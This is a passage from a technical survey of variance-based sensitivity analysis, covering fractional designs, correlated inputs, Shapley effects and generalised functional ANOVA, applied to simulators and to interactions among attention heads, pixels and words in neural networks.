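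A fractional factorial design tests a chosen fraction of the combinations. Three heads have eight possible masks, and the following design uses four of them. In this example, heads A and B are redundant with each other, and C has no effect.

| A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | kept | 1 |
| kept | ablated | ablated | 1 |
| ablated | kept | ablated | 1 |
| ablated | ablated | kept | 0 |

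The average output is 0.5 when C is kept and 1 when C is ablated, so C seems to lower the output. But C is kept exactly when A and B are both kept or both ablated. The effect of C and the interaction between A and B therefore have the same pattern across the four masks and cannot be distinguished from these outputs. Running the other four masks would show that C has no effect.

Larger designs can move the aliasing to terms that matter less. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, studied four optional additions to an AI coding agent: document search, a memory of useful conventions, and two ways of checking files for errors. They ran the eight of 16 combinations that had an even number of additions switched on, so each main effect was aliased only with a three-way interaction. Document search had the largest effect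 on the main validation tasks, lowering the score by 0.037.

The pairs in that design are still aliases of each other. When document search and the final file check were both on or both off, the average score was about 0.01 lower than when only one was on. The other two additions were also both on or both off in those runs, and only those runs, so the difference could come from either pair. It could also be noise, since scores varied by about that much or more between repeated runs.

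Random masks seldom produce perfect aliases, but the patterns of different terms still overlap by chance. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) fitted ten single effects and 45 pair effects to 78 masks of ten components in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. The paper checked that none of the 55 patterns was a combination of the others, which rules out perfect aliasing among those terms. The check does not cover the 120 possible three-way terms, which would bring the total to 175 terms, more than 78 masks can separate. A strong three-way interaction could therefore distort the estimated pair effects. To guard against this, the paper tested the fitted model on 20 further masks.

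### A budget for GPT-2 small

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small give the following numbers of masks. Each mask needs a separate run for every prompt.

| Experiment | Masks | Runs with 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every head alone, from the intact network | 144 | 14,400 |
| Every pair | 10,296 | 1,029,600 |
| Every group of three | 487,344 | 48,734,400 |
| Radial design, N = 1,000 | 145,000 | 14,500,000 |

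The first three experiments measure interactions around the intact network, one order at a time. The radial design gives the total effects of all 144 heads, including interactions of every order. It uses less than a third as many masks as testing every group of three.

On-off inputs allow one improvement to the radial design. Jansen's formula relies on redrawing an input, but at p = 0.9 a redraw leaves the switch unchanged 82% of the time. The researcher can instead flip the switch every time, average the squared changes in output and multiply by p(1 − p). This estimates the same total effect without wasting runs on unchanged inputs.

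Estimating main effects takes far fewer masks. Because the switches are independent, the mean of D_i is the average output over masks that keep component i, minus the average over masks that ablate it. The same batch of random masks can therefore be used for all 144 heads. With p = 0.5 and M masks, the error in the square root of an index is about 1/√M. If main effects make up 80% of the variance, split equally among the heads, the square root of each S_i is about 0.075. With 10,000 masks, the error is about 0.01, small enough to detect every head's main effect.

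The same batch also gives an estimate for every pair, but as in the 50-input simulator example, only strong pairs can be distinguished from noise. If the remaining 20% of the variance were spread evenly over the 10,296 pairs, the square root of each pair index would be 0.0044. Even with 145,000 independent masks, the error would be 0.0026, so hundreds of pairs would have estimates that large by chance alone.

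### Differences from a simulator

Network runs take much less time than most simulator runs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) ablated combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small, which have 1,024 possible masks. The experiment took about 21 minutes on one processor. If the experiment covered every mask, the radial design above would take about two days at the same rate. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies the pick-freeze design to a network's inputs without an emulator. Its sample code uses 121 inputs and N = 32, which requires 3,936 runs. The same number of CATHARE2 runs would take 55 days.

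Gradients also take little compute to calculate, but they describe the effects of small changes, and ablation is a large change. In one of Erramilli's tests, predictions from gradients explained 82% of the variance in the effects of large interventions. Multiplying all the gradients by a single number, fitted to a few real interventions, raised this to 96%. Estimating the effects from many real interventions gave 97%.

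That correction works only when the gradients are wrong by roughly the same factor. The output of the redundant heads can be written as 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ vary continuously between 0 and 1. Both slopes are zero at the intact network, so rescaling them has no effect. The mixed second derivative is −1, which reveals the interaction. Erramilli estimates such second derivatives with Hessian-vector products, each of which gives the change in all the slopes along one chosen direction. This avoids a separate run for every pair, but it still describes only small changes.

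Repeating a network run with the same mask, prompt and replacement values gives the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences, so one pair of runs measures D_i for a given mask and prompt. A climate model with freely evolving weather needs long or repeated runs before a small effect stands out from natural variation. In a network, the remaining uncertainty comes from the researcher's sample of masks, prompts and replacement values. This uncertainty can be small for single ablations. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ranked all 144 heads on two separate sets of prompts for a copying task, and the two rankings correlated at 0.97.

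The number of components offsets much of this advantage. The 64,512 components in Shah and colleagues' version of GPT-2 form about 2.1 billion pairs, and a radial design with N = 1,000 would need 64.5 million masks. Shah and colleagues used 200,000 masks, about three per component, which was enough to fit a useful additive model but far too few to estimate the interaction between every pair.

Grouping components reduces the number of switches. Treating each attention or MLP layer of GPT-2 small as one component leaves 24 switches and 276 pairs. But interactions between heads in the same layer then become part of that layer's main effect, because one switch turns the whole layer on or off. Two redundant heads in the same layer would therefore look like a single important component. Their redundancy would still appear as an interaction if they were in different layers.

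## Correlated inputs and unrealistic combinations

The switches in a random mask are independent by design, but many other inputs are correlated. In energy-market models, the prices of liquid fuels and natural gas account for most of the variance in total cost, and they tend to move together. Kardoš, Edeling and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sensitivity analysis of high-dimensional models with correlated inputs* that ignoring this correlation can make the risks look smaller than they are. Dependence can also arise during an analysis. When Wynn and colleagues kept only the CAM6 settings that matched the default model's present-day climate, the remaining parameter values were no longer independent. In a neural network, the activations of different components vary together from prompt to prompt.

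### Two correlated inputs and no interaction

Let Y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation r. The output variance is 2 + 2r. Once x₁ is known, the average of x₂ is r x₁ and its remaining variance is 1 − r². The average output for a known x₁ is therefore (1 + r)x₁, and the indices are

S₁ = (1 + r)² / (2 + 2r) = (1 + r)/2

T₁ = (1 − r²) / (2 + 2r) = (1 − r)/2

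The same values hold for x₂. At r = 0.8, the main effect is 0.9 and the total effect is 0.1, although a total effect is never smaller than the main effect when inputs are independent. The two total effects add up to 0.2, which cannot be a mean dimension because no term has an order below 1. At r = −0.8, the main effect is 0.1 and the total effect is 0.9, so the gap T₁ − S₁ is 0.8. An analyst who assumed independence would mistake this gap for a strong interaction, although the function has no interactions.

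The gap between an input's total and main effects can also be zero when the input is part of an interaction. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, study Y = x₁ + x₂x₃, where x₃ is correlated with x₁. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.71, the main and total effects of x₃ are both 0.25, even though x₃ enters the function only through its product with x₂.

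Each index keeps one of its meanings when inputs are correlated, as Hahn and colleagues note. S₁ is still the share of variance that disappears, on average, when the analyst learns x₁, and T₁ is the share that remains, on average, when the analyst knows every other input. At r = 0.8, learning either input also reveals most of the other, so S₁ is high and T₁ is low. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (Kucherenko, Klymenko and Shah, 2016) states that the main effect includes the contribution of the dependence between inputs and the total effect excludes it.

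When inputs are correlated, the output variance no longer divides into separate terms. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, apply the usual averaging and subtraction to a sum of two correlated inputs. For x₁ + x₂ at r = 0.8, this gives one-input terms of 1.8x₁ and 1.8x₂ and a pair term of −0.8(x₁ + x₂). The three terms still add up to the function, but the pair term only corrects for what the other two count twice. The terms are also not orthogonal, so their variances add up to 8.8, while the output variance is 3.6. For reasons like these, *Pick and Freeze estimation of sensitivity index for static and dynamic models* (2016) calls the usual notion of an interaction meaningless for dependent inputs.

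### Conditional and independent redrawing

Jansen's formula estimates the total effect by redrawing one input and holding the others fixed. When inputs are correlated, the analyst has to choose which distribution to draw the new value from.

A conditional redraw takes a new value of x₁ from those possible given the current x₂. This keeps the pair realistic and gives the total effect above. An independent redraw takes any value of x₁ without regard to x₂. The mean squared difference between the old and new values is then 2 for any r, so the numerator of the formula is 1 and the index is 1/(2 + 2r).

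| r | Main effect | Total effect, conditional redraw | Index from independent redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

The value of 2.5 cannot be a share of variance, because a share cannot exceed 1. At r = −0.8, the two inputs nearly cancel, so the output has a variance of only 0.4. If x₂ is 2, x₁ is usually near −1.6 and the output near 0.4. Redrawing x₁ independently puts it near 0 instead, which moves the output to about 2, more than three standard deviations from its mean. The ratio exceeds 1 because the numerator includes these large changes, while the denominator is only the output's natural variance of 0.4.

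The index is low at r = 0.8, but the redrawn pairs are just as unrealistic. At either correlation, about 19% of them fall outside the region that contains 99% of real pairs. In this example, the index exceeds one only when r is below −0.5. An index above one is therefore evidence of unrealistic combinations, as Guo and colleagues treat it, but a lower index doesn't show that the combinations were realistic.

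One advantage of an independent redraw, as Hahn and colleagues explain citing earlier work, is that its index is zero only if the output does not depend on the input. The conditional total effect does not have this property. If r = 1, each input determines the other, so a conditional redraw changes nothing and both total effects are zero. The analyst could write the output as 2x₁ or 2x₂, leaving out either input, but fixing both would remove all the variance.

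The analyst can also restore the upper limit of one by drawing all the inputs independently for both the numerator and the denominator. The output variance is then 2 and each index is 0.5. The ordinary ANOVA applies again, but it describes a population of inputs that does not exist.

Some combinations of inputs are impossible, not just rare. Owen and Prieur give the example of a sea turtle's weight as a function of two yes-or-no inputs, whether the turtle is carrying eggs and whether it is male. No turtle is both. If a turtle is carrying eggs, a conditional redraw of its sex always returns female. An independent redraw can return male, but there is no real weight to compare with the model's output for an egg-bearing male. Measuring an interaction requires all four combinations, as in the temperature table, and only three exist here, so we can't tell from the data whether the two effects interact.

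### Sampling, grouping and decorrelating

Kucherenko, Tarantola and Annoni published sampling formulas for the conditional indices in 2012. Kucherenko, Klymenko and Shah (2016), in *Global sensitivity analysis of models with correlated inputs and models with constraints*, describe how to draw the samples with a Gaussian copula, which models the dependence between inputs separately from the distribution of each one:

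1. Draw independent normal values, one for each input.
2. Mix them so that they have the chosen correlations.
3. Convert each value to the same percentile of that input's own distribution.

With a Gaussian copula, the analyst redraws some inputs conditionally by fixing the normal-transformed values of the others and drawing from the conditional normal distribution. Conditional sampling requires a model of the whole joint distribution, and a Gaussian copula can be a poor one if, for example, two inputs are nearly unrelated in ordinary conditions but reach extreme values together.

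The number of runs is another obstacle. According to Kardoš and colleagues, the 2012 method used 65,536 runs for a linear model with three inputs, although this number was cautious and an analyst could use fewer. Even with unlimited runs, the method gives only main and total effects, which do not separate interactions from dependence.

When inputs are subject to a constraint, such as x₁ ≤ x₂, the analyst can draw points from the full box and discard those that violate the constraint. This can be done before running the simulator if the constraint involves only the inputs, but a constraint on the output, such as a minimum level of performance, can only be checked after running it.

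**Grouping** treats correlated inputs as a single input. If the groups are independent of one another, the ordinary ANOVA applies to them exactly. Suppose Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each input has variance 1 and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, at 0.8. The pair accounts for 3.6/4.6, or 78%, of the variance, and x₁ for the other 22%. Grouping doesn't divide the pair's share between x₂ and x₃, which Iooss and Prieur consider unsatisfactory because analysts may need the individual indices. A group's main effect also includes any interactions among its own inputs. If every input is correlated with some other, they may all end up in one group, with an index of 1.

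**Decorrelating** replaces the original inputs with independent ones. In the two-input example, the analyst keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with the part of it that x₁ does not predict. At r = 0.8, x₁ then accounts for 0.9 of the variance and the rest of x₂ for 0.1. If the analyst starts with x₂ instead, x₂ accounts for 0.9 and the rest of x₁ for 0.1. With d inputs, there are d! orders. *Non-parametric methods for global sensitivity analysis of model output with dependent inputs* uses different orders to separate what an input contributes by itself from what it shares with others. The results are hard to interpret because the new inputs are no longer the quantities that an engineer can measure or control. Hahn and colleagues' inverse PCA layer for image networks, which makes the inputs uncorrelated but not fully independent, has the same drawback.

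### Shapley effects

The Shapley effect removes the arbitrary choice of order by averaging over all orders. It comes from a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a team earns among its members. Here the members are inputs, and a group u earns its closed index c(u), the share of variance that it explains. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each raises the explained share, and averages these increases over every order. For two inputs,

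Sh₁ = ½ [c(1) − 0] + ½ [1 − c(2)]

In the two-input example at r = 0.8, this is ½(0.9) + ½(0.1), or 0.5. Iooss and Prieur show that it is 0.5 at every correlation when the two inputs have equal variances and coefficients.

Owen proposed this measure in 2014 for independent inputs, where it divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the temperature table, half of the interaction's share of 0.181 is added to each main effect, so the Shapley effects are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. With independent inputs, an input's Shapley effect lies between its main effect and its total effect. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended the analysis to dependent inputs. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to one, even when some combinations are impossible. If 40% of turtles are females without eggs weighing 100 kg, 10%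 are females with eggs weighing 110 kg and 50% are males weighing 90 kg, the Shapley effects are 0.34 for carrying eggs and 0.66 for being male.

Shapley effects alone don't show whether inputs interact. They are 0.5 and 0.5 for the sum of two correlated inputs, which has no interaction, and also for the product of two independent inputs with mean zero, where all the variance comes from interaction.

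An input can also get a share of the variance without appearing in the function. If Y = x₁ and x₂ has correlation r with x₁, Iooss and Prieur find that x₂ gets r²/2, or 0.32 at r = 0.8. This is correct as a measure of information, because knowing x₂ helps to predict the output, but changing x₂ would not change the output. When two inputs determine each other exactly, they get equal shares, because either one alone predicts the output perfectly. Owen and Prieur show this for 1,000,000x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂ and the x₁ term is therefore far larger.

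Computing exact Shapley effects requires the explained share of every non-empty group of inputs, which means 134 million groups for CATHARE2. Song and colleagues therefore proposed a random-sampling algorithm, and Iooss and Prieur tested a version that samples orderings of the inputs instead of going through them all. They used 730,000 evaluations for the Ishigami function with correlated x₁ and x₃. They then replaced the function with a Gaussian process fitted to 200 runs, which had a Q² of 0.98 and gave satisfactory estimates. Accuracy fell quickly with fewer training runs, and Q² was 0.88 with 100 runs and 0.78 with 50.

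### A functional ANOVA for dependent inputs

The remaining approach keeps the separate terms but no longer requires them all to be orthogonal. Stone used this idea in 1994, and Hooker developed it in 2007 as the generalised functional ANOVA. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs, so no function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone can predict any part of the pair term for x₁ and x₂. Terms for different single inputs may be correlated with each other.

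For x₁ + x₂, the one-input terms are then x₁ and x₂, and the interaction is zero for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Neither the conditional indices nor the Shapley effects could produce this result.

When the analyst converts the terms into shares of variance, the terms can be correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the output variance. In *Sobol' Indices for Sensitivity Analysis with Dependent Inputs*, Hart presents the usual replacement, which is the covariance of each term with the output divided by the output variance. These shares add up to one but can be negative. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 and r = −0.8, x₁ gets −0.33 and x₂ gets 1.33. Owen and Prieur object that an input the function does not depend on would get zero and so rank above x₁. The main effect, conditional total effect and Shapley effect of x₁ are all 0.2 in this case.

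Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2012), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol decomposition for dependent variables*, proved that the decomposition exists when the joint density of the inputs meets certain bounds. Owen and Prieur explain that these bounds exclude distributions in which some combinations of inputs are impossible, and that even normal inputs with a nonzero correlation do not satisfy them. The theorem therefore does not cover the two-input example, although the terms in that example are easy to find by hand.

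Until recently, analysts had no explicit formula for building the terms when the inputs were continuous. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give one in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* for inputs that lie in a bounded box and have a joint density between two positive constants. They start with products of polynomials that each integrate to zero over the range of their input, then divide each product by the joint density of the inputs it contains. Averaging the resulting function over the real inputs cancels the density and leaves an ordinary integral, in which the polynomials integrate to zero as they would for independent uniform inputs. Any function has a unique expansion in these building blocks, so analysts can find the terms by estimating its coefficients, as in a polynomial chaos expansion.

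Ferrere and colleagues tried this on models trained on six data sets with 8 to 81 inputs, such as house prices and bicycle rentals. For the six neural networks, single terms and pairs reproduced between 88% and 99% of the variance in the predictions, and in three of them single terms alone were enough. The remaining variance could come from omitted interactions or from estimation error. The method requires estimates of the input densities, and they leave open how errors in those estimates affect the terms. Density estimates become much less reliable as the number of inputs in a term grows, which is another reason to stop at pairs.

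### Activations that vary together

When a researcher swaps activations between prompts, the activations are the inputs to the experiment, and they depend strongly on one another. In the sentence about John and Mary, several heads may carry the name "Mary". If the researcher replaces one head's output with its output from an unrelated prompt, that head may carry "Alice" while the others still carry "Mary". The network may never produce this disagreement by itself. A large effect could mean that the head matters, or that later layers respond badly to the conflict.

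A conditional replacement avoids the conflict by using only outputs that fit the rest of the network's state. If the other heads carry "Mary", the new output must almost always carry "Mary" too, so the swap changes little and the head seems unimportant. Applied strictly, the method gives every component a total effect of zero. A component's output is a fixed function of the token vectors and the outputs of earlier components, so holding all of these constant leaves only one possible output.

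Researchers therefore have to condition on less than the full state, for instance by swapping the component's content between similar prompts, as Guo and colleagues do. Using more similar prompts makes the combined state more realistic but changes the component's content less. The result depends on how researchers define "similar", so they should report their definition.

The choice of replacement prompts also affects the interaction measured in the same network. Suppose two heads carry the same name, and the network's output falls by 1 whenever they disagree but otherwise stays the same. Replacing either head's output alone creates a disagreement, so the network's output falls by 1. If the researcher replaces both with outputs from the same other prompt, the heads agree and the network's output doesn't change, so the interaction is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the replacements come from two prompts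 with different names, the heads disagree and the network's output falls by 1, so the interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1.

Shapley effects would divide the explained variance among heads that carry the same information, but they would also give a share to a head that later layers ignore. The generalised functional ANOVA could in principle separate dependence from interaction. But earlier activations determine later ones, so most combinations are impossible, which violates the ANOVA's density condition.

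### Independent masks and activations out of range

On/off masks avoid the statistical problem, because the switches stay independent however strongly the activations are correlated across prompts. But masking can still put the network in an unrealistic state. Suppose a quantity in the residual stream varies between −0.5 and 0.5 before 12 components each add 1 to it. On ordinary prompts, the total lies between 11.5 and 12.5. With half the components set to zero, it lies between 5.5 and 6.5, a range that later layers never received in training.

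Such a state can create interactions that play no part in normal use. Suppose a later neuron switches off when the total falls below 10.5. Zeroing any one component has no effect, but zeroing any two turns the neuron off, so every pair interacts strongly around the intact network. These interactions correctly describe how the network responds to masks, which matters to someone who plans to remove components permanently. They do not explain why the network answers one prompt differently from another, because the neuron never switches off on ordinary prompts.

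Mean ablation would keep the total near 12 in this example, but an average can also be unrealistic. If a head outputs +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its average over a balanced set of prompts is 0, a value it never produces. Resample ablation uses only values that the component produces, but it can combine a singular signal from one head with a plural signal from another. A researcher can check whether the inputs to later layers stay within their usual ranges under each mask. To find mismatches between heads, the check has to cover combinations of values as well as each value separately.

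## Interaction order of trained networks, measured at their inputs

An analyst can also leave the network intact and vary its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, treating the whole network as the simulator. Researchers first measured interactions this way in image classifiers, and more recently in language models.

### A digit classifier with 784 inputs

Hoyt and Owen trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. It classified 98.5% of new images correctly. The network computes ten scores, g₀ to g₉, one for each digit. A final step called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

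f_y = exp(g_y) / Σ exp(g_ℓ)

Hoyt and Owen estimated the mean dimension, the average order of the terms, for all ten scores and all ten probabilities. The ANOVA requires independent inputs, so they drew each pixel independently. They ran the analysis with each of 13 distributions: black or white with equal probability, a uniform shade of grey, the pixel's values across all the images, and ten distributions that each used the pixel's values in the images of one digit. Each analysis took at least 784 million evaluations.

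The scores had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 1.92 under every distribution. At 1.35, main effects account for at least 65% of the variance. At 1.92, main effects account for at least 8%, main effects and pairwise interactions together account for at least 54%, and interactions among 100 or more pixels account for at most 0.9%.

All 13 distributions draw the pixels independently, which produces speckled images that look little like handwriting. Hoyt and Owen found it reassuring that the distributions gave such similar results, but that similarity does not show what the mean dimension would be for real images, where neighbouring pixels vary together.

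### Why the softmax raises the order

Most of the estimates for the probabilities were between about 3 and 20. Hoyt and Owen attribute the increase to the exponential in the softmax. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and products can have a high mean dimension.

Suppose 100 pixels each raise or lower a digit's score by 0.3, with equal probability. The score is additive, so its mean dimension is 1. If the digit is always so improbable that the softmax denominator hardly changes, its probability is roughly proportional to a product of 100 factors, each either e^0.3 or e^−0.3. The mean dimension of that product is 7.8.

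The increase is much smaller when the probability is not close to zero. If there are only two digits, equally likely on average, and the pixels change the difference between their scores by the same amounts, the mean dimension of the probability is only about 1.4. This may help explain why Hoyt and Owen usually found a lower mean dimension for a digit's probability when they drew the pixels from images of that digit, which presumably made the digit more probable.

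The estimated mean dimension for the digit 1 was 936 with black-or-white pixels and 4,109 with uniform greys, but a function of 784 inputs cannot have a mean dimension above 784. The network's probability for a 1 barely varied under those distributions, so the calculation divided one tiny, noisy number by another. An analyst should therefore report the output variance alongside the mean dimension.

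Logits, the scores before the softmax, are usually the better output for studying how a network combines evidence, because the softmax adds interactions of its own. Probabilities are the right choice if the question is how often the network will give a certain answer. The difference between two logits is safer to use than a single logit, because a shift common to all the logits changes each one but not the prediction.

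### Where interactions arise in image networks

Hahn and colleagues studied larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Because pixels are correlated, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, with coefficients that are uncorrelated across the data set. After training, they added an inverse PCA layer at the front of the network to convert the coefficients back into pixels. This left the network's answers unchanged but made the coefficients its inputs, so the researchers could replace one coefficient at a time with values from other images. The output they analysed was the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class.

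| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 21.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.2% |

The number after DenseNet or ResNet is the number of layers. Among the ResNets, the mean dimension levelled off after 50 layers. A second estimate for ResNet-101 was 8.06, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. The mean dimension rose during training in all the networks. LeNet-5 learned most of its interactions early, while the deeper networks learned theirs later.

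These numbers measure interactions between PCA patterns, which can differ from interactions between pixels. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, their product has a mean dimension of 2. The variables u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 are also independent, and the same product equals (u² − v²)/2. This is additive in u and v, so its mean dimension in those variables is 1.

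Hahn and colleagues looked for where interactions arise by treating every neuron as an output and averaging the mean dimensions in each layer. Before the activation function is applied, the first layer computes weighted sums of the inputs, so its mean dimension should be 1. In a small network trained on the Ishigami function, it was 1.01 before the activation function and 1.19 after it. The activation function was a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The effect also occurs without training. A network with random weights and 200 random inputs had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLUs and 1.05 with the smoother tanh function.

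Pooling and the final output step also create interactions, as activation functions do. In LeNet-5, the average rose from 0.90 to 1.73 at the second ReLU, and then to 3.22 at a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. It rose from 0.89 to 2.69 at the end, when the network converted its scores into the negative log-probability. Hahn and colleagues' results are therefore not directly comparable with the 1.35 to 1.92 that Hoyt and Owen found for scores alone.

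Several of these averages are below 1, which is impossible for a true mean dimension but can happen when the inputs are dependent. In the earlier sum of two inputs with a correlation of 0.8, for example, the indices from independent redraws add up to 0.56. The PCA weights are uncorrelated but can still be dependent, so the values for whole networks may also be biased. They are more useful for comparing networks than as exact average orders.

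### Larger networks and the Boolean mean dimension

In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of dependence by using only the trained network and no real data. To calculate what they call the Boolean mean dimension, they set every input to −1 or +1 independently, with equal probability. As with on/off switches, flipping each input in turn gives its total effect, and the total effects add up to the mean dimension.

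They used it to study double descent. As a network gets larger, its test error often rises to a peak at about the size where it can just fit every training example, then falls again. For a simplified network with a fixed random first layer, they calculated that the Boolean mean dimension peaks at the same size. Experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, although most used some deliberately wrong training labels, which make the peaks easier to see.

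The Boolean mean dimension also rose when the researchers trained a network on random labels before the correct ones, which increased its test error. In another experiment, it was highest for the networks whose answers changed after the fewest random pixel flips. But minimising it is not a good way to choose a network, because very strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) lowered it and still gave poor predictions.

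Hahn and colleagues found higher mean dimensions in deeper networks, whereas Demyanenko and colleagues found that, past the peak, larger networks had lower mean dimensions. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Hahn and colleagues changed the number of layers or the whole architecture, while Demyanenko and colleagues made layers wider. The two groups also used different inputs. Together, the results show that the number of parameters alone does not determine the order of interactions.

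### Sobol indices for a single image

The studies above describe a network's behaviour over many inputs. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* instead explains one prediction at a time. It divides an image into an 11 × 11 grid and gives each region a random brightness between its original level and black. Jansen's formula then gives each region's total effect on the score for the predicted class.

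The method uses 3,936 runs per image, compared with 8,000 for RISE, an earlier random-mask method. The study scored the explanations by removing the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring how quickly the prediction weakened, with lower scores being better. On one network, the Sobol method scored 0.121 and RISE 0.127. With only 492 runs, the Sobol method scored 0.151, while removing pixels at random scored 0.235. 492 runs are too few to give precise indices, but the method only needs to rank the regions.

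Comparing total effects with main effects shows which regions matter only in combination. In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears were important only if an eye was also visible.

The method did less well on text, where it removed about half of the words in each run. In a test with the language model BERT, it scored 0.662, while removing one word at a time scored 0.531 (lower is better). Removing only about 5% of the words improved its score to 0.527. The retention probability therefore matters for words as it does for components. In a film review, removing half of the words often removes the ones that support the prediction.

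In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) used up to 65,536 sample points to analyse an eight-input network that predicts diabetes. Sobol analysis is feasible for larger image networks if pixels are grouped into regions, although Miao and Matveev describe it as practically impossible.

### Words and sentences in language models

Recent studies apply similar methods to prompts with hundreds of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) either keeps each word or sentence or replaces it with a placeholder. It then expands the model's output as a Fourier series in these binary inputs, which is the functional ANOVA when each input is kept with probability 0.5. The squared coefficient of each term is that term's variance.

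There are far too many possible terms to estimate them all, so SPEX searches for the few large ones:

1. It chooses masks that deliberately alias the terms, so that the runs give only the sum of the terms in each of several hundred groups.
2. If a group contains just one large term, its sum is close to that term.
3. It repeats the runs with the settings of certain inputs reversed. This changes the sign of the sum in a pattern that depends on which inputs the term contains. An error-correcting code, of the kind that repairs damaged digital messages, identifies the inputs from this pattern.

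This takes about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, and Kang and colleagues used it with up to about 1,000 inputs. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it found the interaction between "never" and "fails", whereas methods that score words separately gave each a positive effect. In a question-answering prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer.

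Most of the large terms had fewer than five inputs, but the search was biased towards this result because Kang and colleagues set the code to identify sets of at most five. Predictions for new masks are a better test. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied SPEX to 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, adding masks until the terms explained more than 90% of the variance. The terms that SPEX missed, of any order, therefore accounted for less than 10% of the variance in those examples.

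ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the masked outputs and reads the terms from them, which takes about a tenth as many runs. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of a much longer list. Additive models stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, so the interactions were too large to ignore.

Butler and colleagues also found a hierarchy among the large terms. If a set of words had a large term, the sets made by leaving out one word usually did too. They report rates above 80%, but their measure counts every main effect as a success, which raises the figure. A hierarchy can also come from the expansion itself. Suppose a phrase has an effect only when all five of its words are present. With a retention probability of 0.5, its variance divides equally among all 31 non-empty subsets of the five words. The five-way term gets only 3%, and the mean dimension is 2.6,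 even though the effect requires all five words.

### Interactions measured from a fixed prompt

Another group of studies uses AND and OR interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the phrase "green hand" as an example of an AND interaction, because the two words together suggest a beginner. AND interactions come from an anchored decomposition that starts with every selected word masked, and OR interactions from one that starts with the complete prompt. The researchers divide the output between the two types to keep the number of large terms as small as possible, so a short list of interactions is partly a result of the fitting.

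These methods run the network on every possible mask, so they can handle only a few inputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) selects ten words from each prompt, which gives 1,024 masks, and keeps the other words fixed. Any interaction that involves one of the fixed words appears as a lower-order term.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) warns that a little noise in the output can strongly affect the estimated interactions, especially high-order ones. A term of order m adds and subtracts 2^m outputs. If each output has an independent error of the same size, a ten-way term has 32 times the error of a single output. Fourier coefficients avoid this because they average the outputs over the masks.

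*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures the interaction between two inputs and defines its order as the number of other inputs present at the time. Across many networks and tasks, it found strong interactions at low and high orders and weak ones in between, so pairs interacted most strongly when nearly all other inputs were missing or nearly all were present. "Order" has a different meaning in the finding that low orders dominate, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

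If a function had only main effects and pair terms, each pair would interact equally strongly in every context. The result is therefore evidence for terms of order three or higher, but it does not show how much of the variance they account for. Random masks that keep each input with probability 0.5 could easily underestimate these interactions. With 100 inputs, nearly all such masks keep between 35 and 65, the range where the study found that pairs interact least.

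### A task that requires three words

The task can also determine the interaction order. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave language models sentences such as one stating that the time from January to March is the same as the time from May to an unnamed month. The answer, July, depends on all three named months. If each month is equally likely, knowing any two of them doesn't help predict the answer. A model that solved the task perfectly, with scores that depended only on the correct answer, would therefore have no main effects or pair terms.

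Arora and colleagues varied the three months independently over all 1,728 combinations. Every combination makes a meaningful sentence, so this avoids unrealistic inputs. They then applied the functional ANOVA to the internal activations at the last word. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the interaction between the first two months was most important around layers 15 to 17, where removing it sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, the three-way term became essential. In later layers, keeping only this term and the average activation made the model more accurate than leaving all activations unchanged.

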